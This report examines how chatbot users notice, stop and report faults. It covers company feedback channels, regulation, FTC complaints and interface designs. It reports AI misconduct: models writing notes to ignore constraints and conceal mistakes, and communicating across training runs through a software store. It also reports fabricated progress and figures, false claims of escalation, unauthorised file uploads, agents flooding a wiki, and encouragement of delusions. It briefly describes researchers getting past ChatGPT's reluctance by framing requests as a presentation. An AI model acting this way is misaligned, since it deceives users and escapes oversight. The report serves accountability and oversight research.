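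Anthropic asks people who email about a safety problem to include enough detail for its staff to replicate it. That is reasonable when a certain question always triggers the fault, but much harder to do when the fault develops over weeks, as in Allan Brooks's case, because the cause may lie in thousands of earlier messages.

OpenAI also pays for some reports. Its Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers harmful actions by agents if the report shows plausible and material harm. It also covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's agent, if they work at least half the time. Other flaws may earn a reward if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A chatbot that gradually comes to agree with a delusion has no such fix, so a report like Brooks's might not qualify.

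### What users hear back

OpenAI says it will tell people whether it took action on their report, "as appropriate". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested this in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. They sometimes wrote that the material was for a presentation, to get past ChatGPT's reluctance. ChatGPT produced fictional suicide notes and instructions for a very low-calorie diet.

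In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers reported the 20 most harmful replies separately through OpenAI's web form, choosing "Violence and self-harm" and then a more specific category. They received one answer in two weeks. It arrived after seven days, did not identify which report it was about, and did not address the harmful replies.

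All 20 reports came from one account and concerned two conversations, so OpenAI's staff may have handled them together and may have acted without replying. But a real teenager could not have known this or whether to try another route. Few users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey heard back either.

According to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*, users who contact the support team first talk to a virtual assistant, and a human may join if the assistant cannot resolve the issue. The assistant therefore has to recognise a serious report about a chatbot. Even users who get past it may not get much help, as Brooks found.

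### Faults that companies find without a report

OpenAI has also started looking at how users react to find faults in ChatGPT. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company's models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. The models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and then group similar cases.

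Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, gave delivery times and made up its progress, while the user waited for hours. In another, a user gave ambiguous instructions for an Excel macro, a small program that automates work in a spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all their data. Sheahan notes that this mistake would have been hard to detect if the user had not come back to explain what happened.

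Newer models were better than older ones at using this implicit feedback, so the method should improve. Its main weakness is that it starts with users who become unhappy, so it will tend to miss sycophancy. Sheahan reports that the models also found some faults users seemed not to notice, but only in conversations where something had already upset the user. Sheahan does not say how many of the faults OpenAI fixed.

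### OpenAI's six incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI published six incidents in which its models had misbehaved. None is known to have begun with a user's report. At least three happened during training, when no member of the public was present:

- A model wrote notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints and feel no obligation to be subservient.
- Another model left itself instructions to conceal mistakes.
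- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board.

In the other three, models invented earnings figures after failing to find the real ones, uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, or uploaded them despite instructions to use only local files. A user might have spotted some of this. But in one case the model uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source, and the citation would have looked ordinary.

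OpenAI announced a disclosure procedure at the same time. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases may take longer. As Fried and Sabin describe the procedure, a user's report would lead to a disclosure only if an employee flagged it.

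The procedure is also voluntary. OpenAI can still keep incidents to itself, as Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. It did so earlier that year, when its agents wrote about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers revealed the incident by reconstructing deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki's owners were not using the agents, so they could not report the problem by rating a reply.

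### What the law covers

An ordinary bad reply, such as a wrong date or a flattering verdict on a business plan, falls outside most of the rules below.

| Rule | What it provides | Does an ordinary bad reply qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play's policy on AI-generated content | Android apps that generate content must let users report offensive material without leaving the app | Only if it is offensive |
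| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers must offer an easy way to complain and publish how, and how soon, they respond | Probably |
| EU Digital Services Act | Services that host content must accept reports of illegal content | Only if it is illegal |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, and anyone may complain to an authority about a breach of the Act | No, unless it causes serious harm or breaches the Act |
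| California's SB 53 | Anyone can report a "critical safety incident" to a state office | No |
| California's SB 243 | People harmed by a breach of its rules can sue the operator of a companion chatbot | Only if it breaks one of those rules |

China's rule comes closest to a general right to complain about a chatbot, because it does not limit complaints to illegal content. However, it requires providers to respond to complaints, which is weaker than requiring them to fix the fault.

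Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires an easily accessible tool for reporting illegal content, according to Das NETTZ (2025), a German organisation that works against online hate. OpenAI offers a form for this purpose. HateAid (2025), which supports people who face digital violence, notes that each member state decides what is illegal. A chatbot's reply may therefore be illegal in one country and legal in another, and dangerous dieting advice like Tessa's may be legal in all of them.

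How much of the Act applies to ChatGPT is less clear, because lawmakers mainly had social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, because it answers search queries but also stores what users type and the custom chatbots they build. Brandstätter (2025) reports in *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* that the European Commission was considering in October 2025 whether to designate ChatGPT as a search engine that poses systemic risks.

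ChatGPT's search feature has enough users to be designated under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2026, about four times the Act's threshold of 45 million. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce wider risks from the service. This could help more with sycophancy than a better reporting form would, because it doesn't depend on users complaining.

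Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report under the EU's AI Act from OpenAI about the German wiki, though the Commission would not say when it received it. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" for outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Users can complain to a national authority only if there are grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, and a wrong answer from a chatbot is not enough on its own.

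### California's public reporting portal

SB 53 lets members of the public report directly to the state, but only about very serious incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where they can do so confidentially. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the kinds of incident the law covers, including harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by losing control of a model. Summer Yue lost control of an agent when it began clearing her inbox against her orders, but she could not have reported it this way because nobody was hurt.

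According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, the person reporting must also explain why the incident qualifies. A user may know that an agent ignored an instruction but not whether that meets the legal definition. Developers, who know far more about their models, must report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, according to Plural Policy's summary of the law, so outsiders will learn little from them. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the state's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, the public has no official count of these incidents.

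SB 243 gives users of companion chatbots a different remedy, the right to sue. It also sets specific duties for companies, including having a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, stresses that people can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. A lawsuit requires an injury, money and time. It can compensate someone for past harm, and the threat of one may make companies more careful, but a user cannot use it to flag a worrying reply before it hurts anyone.

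### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sets a lower bar for complaints. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* reports that the FTC received 93 about ChatGPT in roughly the year to summer 2025. Gizmodo obtained them through a freedom of information request. Some were about subscriptions or fake ChatGPT sites. Others were about replies that caused physical harm, such as feeding advice that made a puppy ill and cleaning instructions that left someone with burning skin.

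In April 2025, a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that ChatGPT had claimed to be contacting human support every hour and to have saved the user's writing. The user waited for help that never came, and got back mostly blank documents and fragments. ChatGPT misled Brooks in the same way in late May, so the FTC had a description of the fault weeks before he tried to report his own conversation. It is unknown whether the FTC passed the complaint to OpenAI. The agency uses complaints to look for patterns and does not resolve individual cases.

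In another complaint, a mother in Utah said ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, that his parents were dangerous and that he should not take his medication. She hadn't found a phone number for OpenAI. The thumbs-down button was of little use to her, because the conversation was her son's and he may have agreed with the replies.

The FTC removed the names, so Gizmodo could not verify the complaints. Some are also hard to interpret. One user in North Carolina accused the company of stealing their "soulprint". A busy reviewer might discard this unfounded accusation, but it might be a sign that a chatbot had encouraged a delusion, which would make the complaint valuable evidence. Another user submitted their complaint as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT helped to write it.

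The 93 complaints are a poor measure of how often ChatGPT misbehaves. About 700 million people worldwide use it each week, and most of them probably never think of writing to the FTC about a chatbot.

The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began in the summer of 2026 and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which draws on reports by CBS and ABC. The FTC has not said which conduct it is examining or whether users' complaints played a part.

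State investigations of Character.AI followed a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a child who had used the service, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company is now bankrupt, and in October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for consumer protections in any sale, partly because the company holds users' private conversations about their mental health. Users who include an intimate conversation in a report to a company take a similar risk, since the company may later be sold.

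### What medicine does with reports

Drug regulators also depend on reports from people who rarely report problems. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir estimated that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. As with chatbots, though, a low reporting rate can be enough. If 6% of patients who have a side effect report it, 50 such patients have about a 95% chance of producing at least one report.

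A single report rarely proves that a drug caused the harm. But regulators pool doctors' and patients' reports about each drug and can investigate when one reaction comes up unusually often. This helps them find side effects that are too rare to show up in a trial of a few thousand people.

Reports about chatbots mostly don't go to one shared place. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter notes that Britain and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines but have no comparable requirement for chatbots. Users' feedback goes to the companies, which treat it as sensitive commercial data. If five people report the same dangerous health advice to five different companies, no one may see all five reports. Reiter suggests requiring companies to report safety problems and making it easy for users to do so.

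Doctors can also find harm that patients never report. Reiter describes a Danish study that searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 and found 38 cases in which chatbot use had harmed a patient, for example by strengthening a delusion. These were fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. The true number is probably higher, because the search could only find cases in which a clinician saw the patient and recorded the chatbot's role. But the search could find patients who were delighted with their chatbot and so would not have filed a complaint.

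Companies have legitimate reasons to keep raw feedback private. Even without a name, a conversation can identify someone by describing their family or illness. The volume is also large, and much of it is noise. After a warning, Anthropic may stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones, and OpenAI also reserves the right to act against misuse. These reasons apply much less to totals. A company could publish how many reports it received about medical advice or false claims of escalation, and how many led to a change, without releasing any conversations.

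## Designs for stopping and reporting

A company that wants users to catch more faults can change what users see, how they stop a chatbot and what happens to their complaints. Researchers have tested a few such changes, mostly on small groups of people or on language models simulating users. The evidence for other changes comes from single cases, such as Summer Yue's struggle to stop OpenClaw from clearing her inbox.

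### Helping users notice

A chatbot can show its sources, but a link helps only people who open it. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users about how they deal with bad replies. One said a chatbot would make up one or two out of five papers it cited. Another admitted not checking every line and called the process "more of a gut check".

Showing people that an answer is wrong works better than inviting them to check it. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned to distrust an unreliable chatbot only once they saw the right answers. A company can't show users the right answer to every question, but its software can check some claims. If Claude says it has emailed the landlord, the app could show the message from the sent folder, or a notice that it isn't there.

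Asking a chatbot to explain itself is less reliable than checking a record of the files an agent opened and the commands it ran, although few users will read a long record. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a ChatGPT-like interface with extra tools, including a button for asking the model how it interpreted the user's feedback. They argue that an explanation written after the reply can stay faithful to what the model produced. But the explanation can also be made up, as ChatGPT's was when a user asked about its dead links.

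### Asking at the right moment

Users who are asked to approve everything an agent does soon answer carelessly, a problem known as approval fatigue. The agent would do better to ask only when it has probably misunderstood the user. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) tested Loci, a program that looks for the misunderstanding after a user rejects a proposal.

Loci keeps a list of everything the assistant thinks the user has asked for. For each requirement *i*, it estimates the probability *c*ᵢ that the assistant got it wrong:

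*c*ᵢ = the sum of *b*(*x*) over every option *x* that requirement *i* rules out

Here *b*(*x*) is the probability that *x* is what the user really wants, given the conversation so far and the rejection.

Suppose an assistant has recorded that a user wants a direct flight before 6 p.m. for under £200. It proposes the only flight that fits, and the user says no. Three other flights are available. Two are direct but leave after 6, and one leaves before 6 but has a stop. If each is equally likely to be the right one, there is a two in three chance that the assistant misunderstood the departure time and a one in three chance that it misunderstood the need for a direct flight. All three cost under £200, so it has no reason to doubt the price.

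Loci keeps a requirement if its score is low, prompts the user to confirm it if the score is moderate, and drops it without a prompt if the score is high. The user gets a specific question about the most likely mistake and doesn't have to work out where the conversation went wrong.

In one test, Morosini and colleagues had the small model Llama 3.1 8B play both sides of a game like Twenty Questions and pick out its own likely mistakes. Using Loci's choices instead of the model's cut the further exchanges needed by 41%. A model that has misunderstood a request may therefore be a poor judge of when to ask about it.

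These tests used only simulated users, who never changed their minds, and the right answer was always on a list of known options. Such a list exists for booking flights but not for giving advice about a divorce.

### Stopping and undoing

Yue's experience with OpenClaw suggests that a stop control is most dependable when software outside the model runs it. A good control would also stop any helper agents and background processes. The software would then list what it had stopped, because the agent's own account is not enough, as one Cursor user found.

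Undoing a turn is easy in a plain chat because nothing has happened outside the conversation. FeedbackGPT has undo and redo buttons that let users step back without losing the rest of the conversation. Of the 20 people who tested FeedbackGPT, two restarted a conversation while using ordinary ChatGPT and none did so while using FeedbackGPT, but these numbers are too small to prove that the buttons helped.

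An agent's actions are harder to reverse, so it helps to delay or contain them. Software could hold an agent's emails for a few minutes before sending them and move deleted files to a recycle bin. Replit's decision to separate development databases from live ones follows the same principle. These measures give users more time to notice a fault, though a short delay won't help someone whose agent works overnight.

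The software should also tell users what they can undo, because an agent may get this wrong, as Replit's did with Jason Lemkin's database.

### Why a new chat can beat another correction

After stopping a conversation that has gone wrong, a user can correct the chatbot or start again. The best evidence on this choice comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on tasks such as writing code and solving mathematics problems.

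In the main test, a simulated user revealed each task one piece at a time. For example, the user first asked when Jay would be ready for a snowball fight, and only later said how many snowballs he could make in an hour and how many melted. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the whole task at once.

The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers. Their best attempts were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models that reason at length before answering had these problems just as badly.

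Laban and Hayashi also tested whether repeating the information helped. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four kinds of task.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
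| One piece per turn, then all the pieces listed at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given a list of all the pieces of a task in a new chat, but only 76.6 when given the list at the end of an old one. The model had the same information both times, so the old conversation must have lowered its score. A user may therefore get better results by pasting the full list into a new chat than by restating everything in the same one.

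Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the chatbot to consolidate everything the user has told it, then starting a new chat with the result. The user should read this summary before using it, because it comes from the same model that misunderstood the conversation and may repeat the mistake.

Restarting a conversation works less well if the user doesn't carry over the useful information. Morosini and colleagues tested restarts that kept only the answer the user had just rejected. The table gives the average number of further exchanges needed to reach the right answer.

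| Method | Guessing games | Simulated bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Check recorded requirements, latest first | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Loci | 8.1 | 2.6 |

Restarting took little effort in the bookings, where the user could restate the area or price range, but much more in the guessing games, where the assistant had to work out the answer again from yes-or-no questions. A product could make restarting easier with a button that opens a new chat with an editable list of what the user has said, leaving out the chatbot's replies. Neither study tried such a button on real users.

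Laban and Hayashi studied conversations with missing details, not ones in which a user had pointed out an error, so their results are only indirect evidence about corrections. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But Chen, Wu and Leskovec write in *Found in Conversation* (2026) that even the most advanced models still do worse when they receive a task in pieces. After training with their method, several small open models that received a task in pieces performed 92% to 100% as well as when they received it in one message. If large chatbots improve as much, users will have less reason to start again.

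### Chats that the product ends

Some chatbots can now end a conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer apps. Claude is supposed to use it only when a user asks it to, or as a last resort when a user remains abusive or harmful after several attempts to redirect them. Anthropic's main motive was to protect Claude in case it has welfare, which the company considers highly uncertain.

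Claude's ability to end abusive chats seems hard to trigger by accident. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude kept talking when the journalist tried to provoke it into ending a chat. Users whose chat does end can open a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The closed chat also has a "Give feedback" button, which prompts users to report a mistaken ending while the conversation is still in front of them.

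OpenAI announced a different version on 30 October 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs of someone fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that this applies to all users, not only teenagers. OpenAI said the safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks.

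The two companies have made different choices about people who may be dangerous. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, presumably so it can still try to help. OpenAI's plan could cut off someone in a similar position, which would stop ChatGPT from reinforcing the person's fixation but might also end a conversation that was calming them down. Neither announcement includes a test of which approach prevents more harm.

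OpenAI's system could also end harmless chats, such as one with a novelist planning a murder scene or a woman describing her partner's threats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI's post does not define the warning signs or give the number of chats ChatGPT has ended.

Both features respond mainly to what the user does, so they offer little protection when the chatbot misbehaves. Neither would likely have helped Allan Brooks, who wasn't abusive or violent.

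A safeguard for someone like him would monitor the chatbot's replies instead, using detection tools like those Adler ran on one of Brooks's conversations. After a long run of flagged replies, the app could pause the chat, explain why, and suggest that the user describe the idea from scratch to someone else. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing Chat was a cruder safeguard. A pause might suit an attached or distressed user better than an abrupt ending, but a company would need to test that with such users.

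### Getting reports that someone can use

Many people who notice a fault don't report it, or send a complaint too vague to act on. From their interviews, Sharma and colleagues identified four barriers to good feedback:

- The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user gives up.
- Checking a reply takes too much effort.
- The user can't put the problem into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- The user gives too little detail, often just by repeating the request.

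One person said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives." The five less experienced users tended to abandon the chat, and some hadn't known they could give feedback.

Sharma and colleagues designed FeedbackGPT to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two replies side by side, or open a panel where the model asked questions to help them explain what was wrong. In the test, 20 people each wrote one document with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT.

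| Messages giving feedback | With ChatGPT | With FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The difference in clarity could easily be due to chance, but the others are larger than chance would normally produce. FeedbackGPT automatically added highlighted passages to the user's message, which may explain some of the extra length. Participants had all the tools at once, so the test can't show which helped.

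Better feedback took more effort, and participants were about equally satisfied with the documents they produced. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. Participants were also trying to improve their own documents, whereas someone who reports a dangerous reply to a company gets no such benefit. A reporting form should therefore include the tools that save effort, such as highlighting a sentence, which takes seconds and shows a reviewer where to look in a long conversation.

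Other tools help people investigate a fault together. WeAudit, a research system from Carnegie Mellon University, lets users compare an AI system's outputs side by side, discuss possible harms with other users and write reports for developers. Its designers tested it with users over three weeks and interviewed people who work on generative AI in industry. They found it helped users notice possible harms and describe them in a way developers could act on.

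People also need a reason to report. Sharma and colleagues recommend showing users how a company uses their feedback. They cite research showing that people in organisations gave more feedback when the benefits were clear, but they did not test this with chatbots. A company could usefully acknowledge a report by identifying it, stating whether a person had read it and later explaining what had changed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate received only one answer to its 20 reports about ChatGPT, and that answer did none of these things.

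A chatbot should also tell users the truth about whether it can pass on a report, which ChatGPT did not do with Brooks. A company could carry out the kind of testing Adler recommends by asking a model, in thousands of varied conversations, to report a problem, and counting how often it falsely claims to have done so.

The company could also let users check a chatbot's claim that it has reported something. When a user asks to report a problem, the chatbot could open the real form with the conversation attached, and the user would decide whether to send it. The app would then list the submitted report in its own menu, with a reference number. The model must not be able to edit this list, because a model that makes up an escalation could also make up a reference number.

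### Finding dissatisfied users without asking

Companies can look for dissatisfaction in what users write next, which takes no effort from users. When Nam and colleagues tried this on messages from Google's developers, their model's label matched human judgement for 75% of the messages they checked. Developers who wrote more negatively were slightly less likely to use the assistant over the following weeks, which suggests that tone partly reflects how satisfied people are.

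*Beyond Fluent Responses* sets a harder test, using conversations from Kim's study in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came directly after such a reply. The researchers tried to pick out these messages and scored each method by average precision, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. The best method scored 33.2%, while random guessing would score 17.8%.

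GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when given only the user's message. When it was also given the chatbot's previous reply, its score fell to 19.9%, barely better than guessing. It may have misclassified ordinary changes of topic as displeasure. Some users also showed little sign of their dissatisfaction. One wrote only "SHORTER" after ChatGPT drafted an Instagram profile for a watch shop.

Google's human checkers judged whether a message sounded negative, whereas Kim's participants reported how they had felt about the reply. A model that recognises annoyed messages well can still miss many annoyed users, because many of them write politely or briefly. Kim's study is small, though, and participants may not have marked every reply that dissatisfied them.

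Microsoft used GPT-4 to identify patterns in how Copilot users express satisfaction and dissatisfaction, then to rate other conversations using those patterns. The method scored 77.4 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 74.1 when GPT-4 rated conversations without the patterns. Microsoft tested it on conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it may work less well for the great majority of users, who never press either button.

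This kind of detection also reduces users' privacy. Someone who presses thumbs-down chooses to share a conversation, but an automatic system may read the conversations of people who never gave feedback. Microsoft removed personal information from the conversations and allowed only approved researchers to see them. A company could go further and give its staff only totals and summaries, as Anthropic did for the Stanford study, but then nobody could follow up on an individual dangerous case.

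Nam and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly accurate method would miss faults that users are happy with. A company therefore also has to examine some conversations regardless of whether the user seems happy.

### Measuring whether it works

A company can't judge its reporting system by counting complaints, because the count leaves out every fault that nobody reported. It needs to find faulty responses without relying on user reports. Expert reviewers could look for them in a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to this, and the company could then check what those users did after each faulty response.

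Suppose reviewers find 400 bad turns, and users protected themselves in 80 of them (20%) by correcting or stopping the chatbot, but reported only four (1%) to the company. The 20% estimate is fairly precise, but with only four reports, the true reporting rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The company would need a much larger sample to tell whether a new report button had doubled the rate.

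Reporting rates should be calculated separately for each type of fault. If users report 5% of broken links and none of the flattery, the overall rate will rise whenever broken links make up a larger share of faults, even if users have become no better at oversight.

A company could compare two designs for a warning or report button more quickly by showing paid testers a planted fault that looks dangerous but can do no harm. Anthropic tested permission prompts this way.

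The company should measure speed by how long a report waits before a person who can judge it reads it, and automatic replies shouldn't count. It shouldn't average the waits only for reports that staff have read. If staff read 60 of 100 serious reports within a day and never open the other 40, that average will be under a day. The share of all reports read within a day, 60%, is a better measure because it includes the unread reports.

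The company should track how many confirmed faults led to a change, and repeat the original test to see whether the change worked. A drop in complaints doesn't prove the fault is fixed, because users may have given up reporting it or it may have become harder to notice.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. Bot Mutiny reports that the safety report will explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to community safety issues, and will include relevant data. OpenAI's announcement focuses on preventing violence by users. The company could publish the same kind of data about ChatGPT's own faults, including how many users reported them, how long it took to handle the reports and what it changed.
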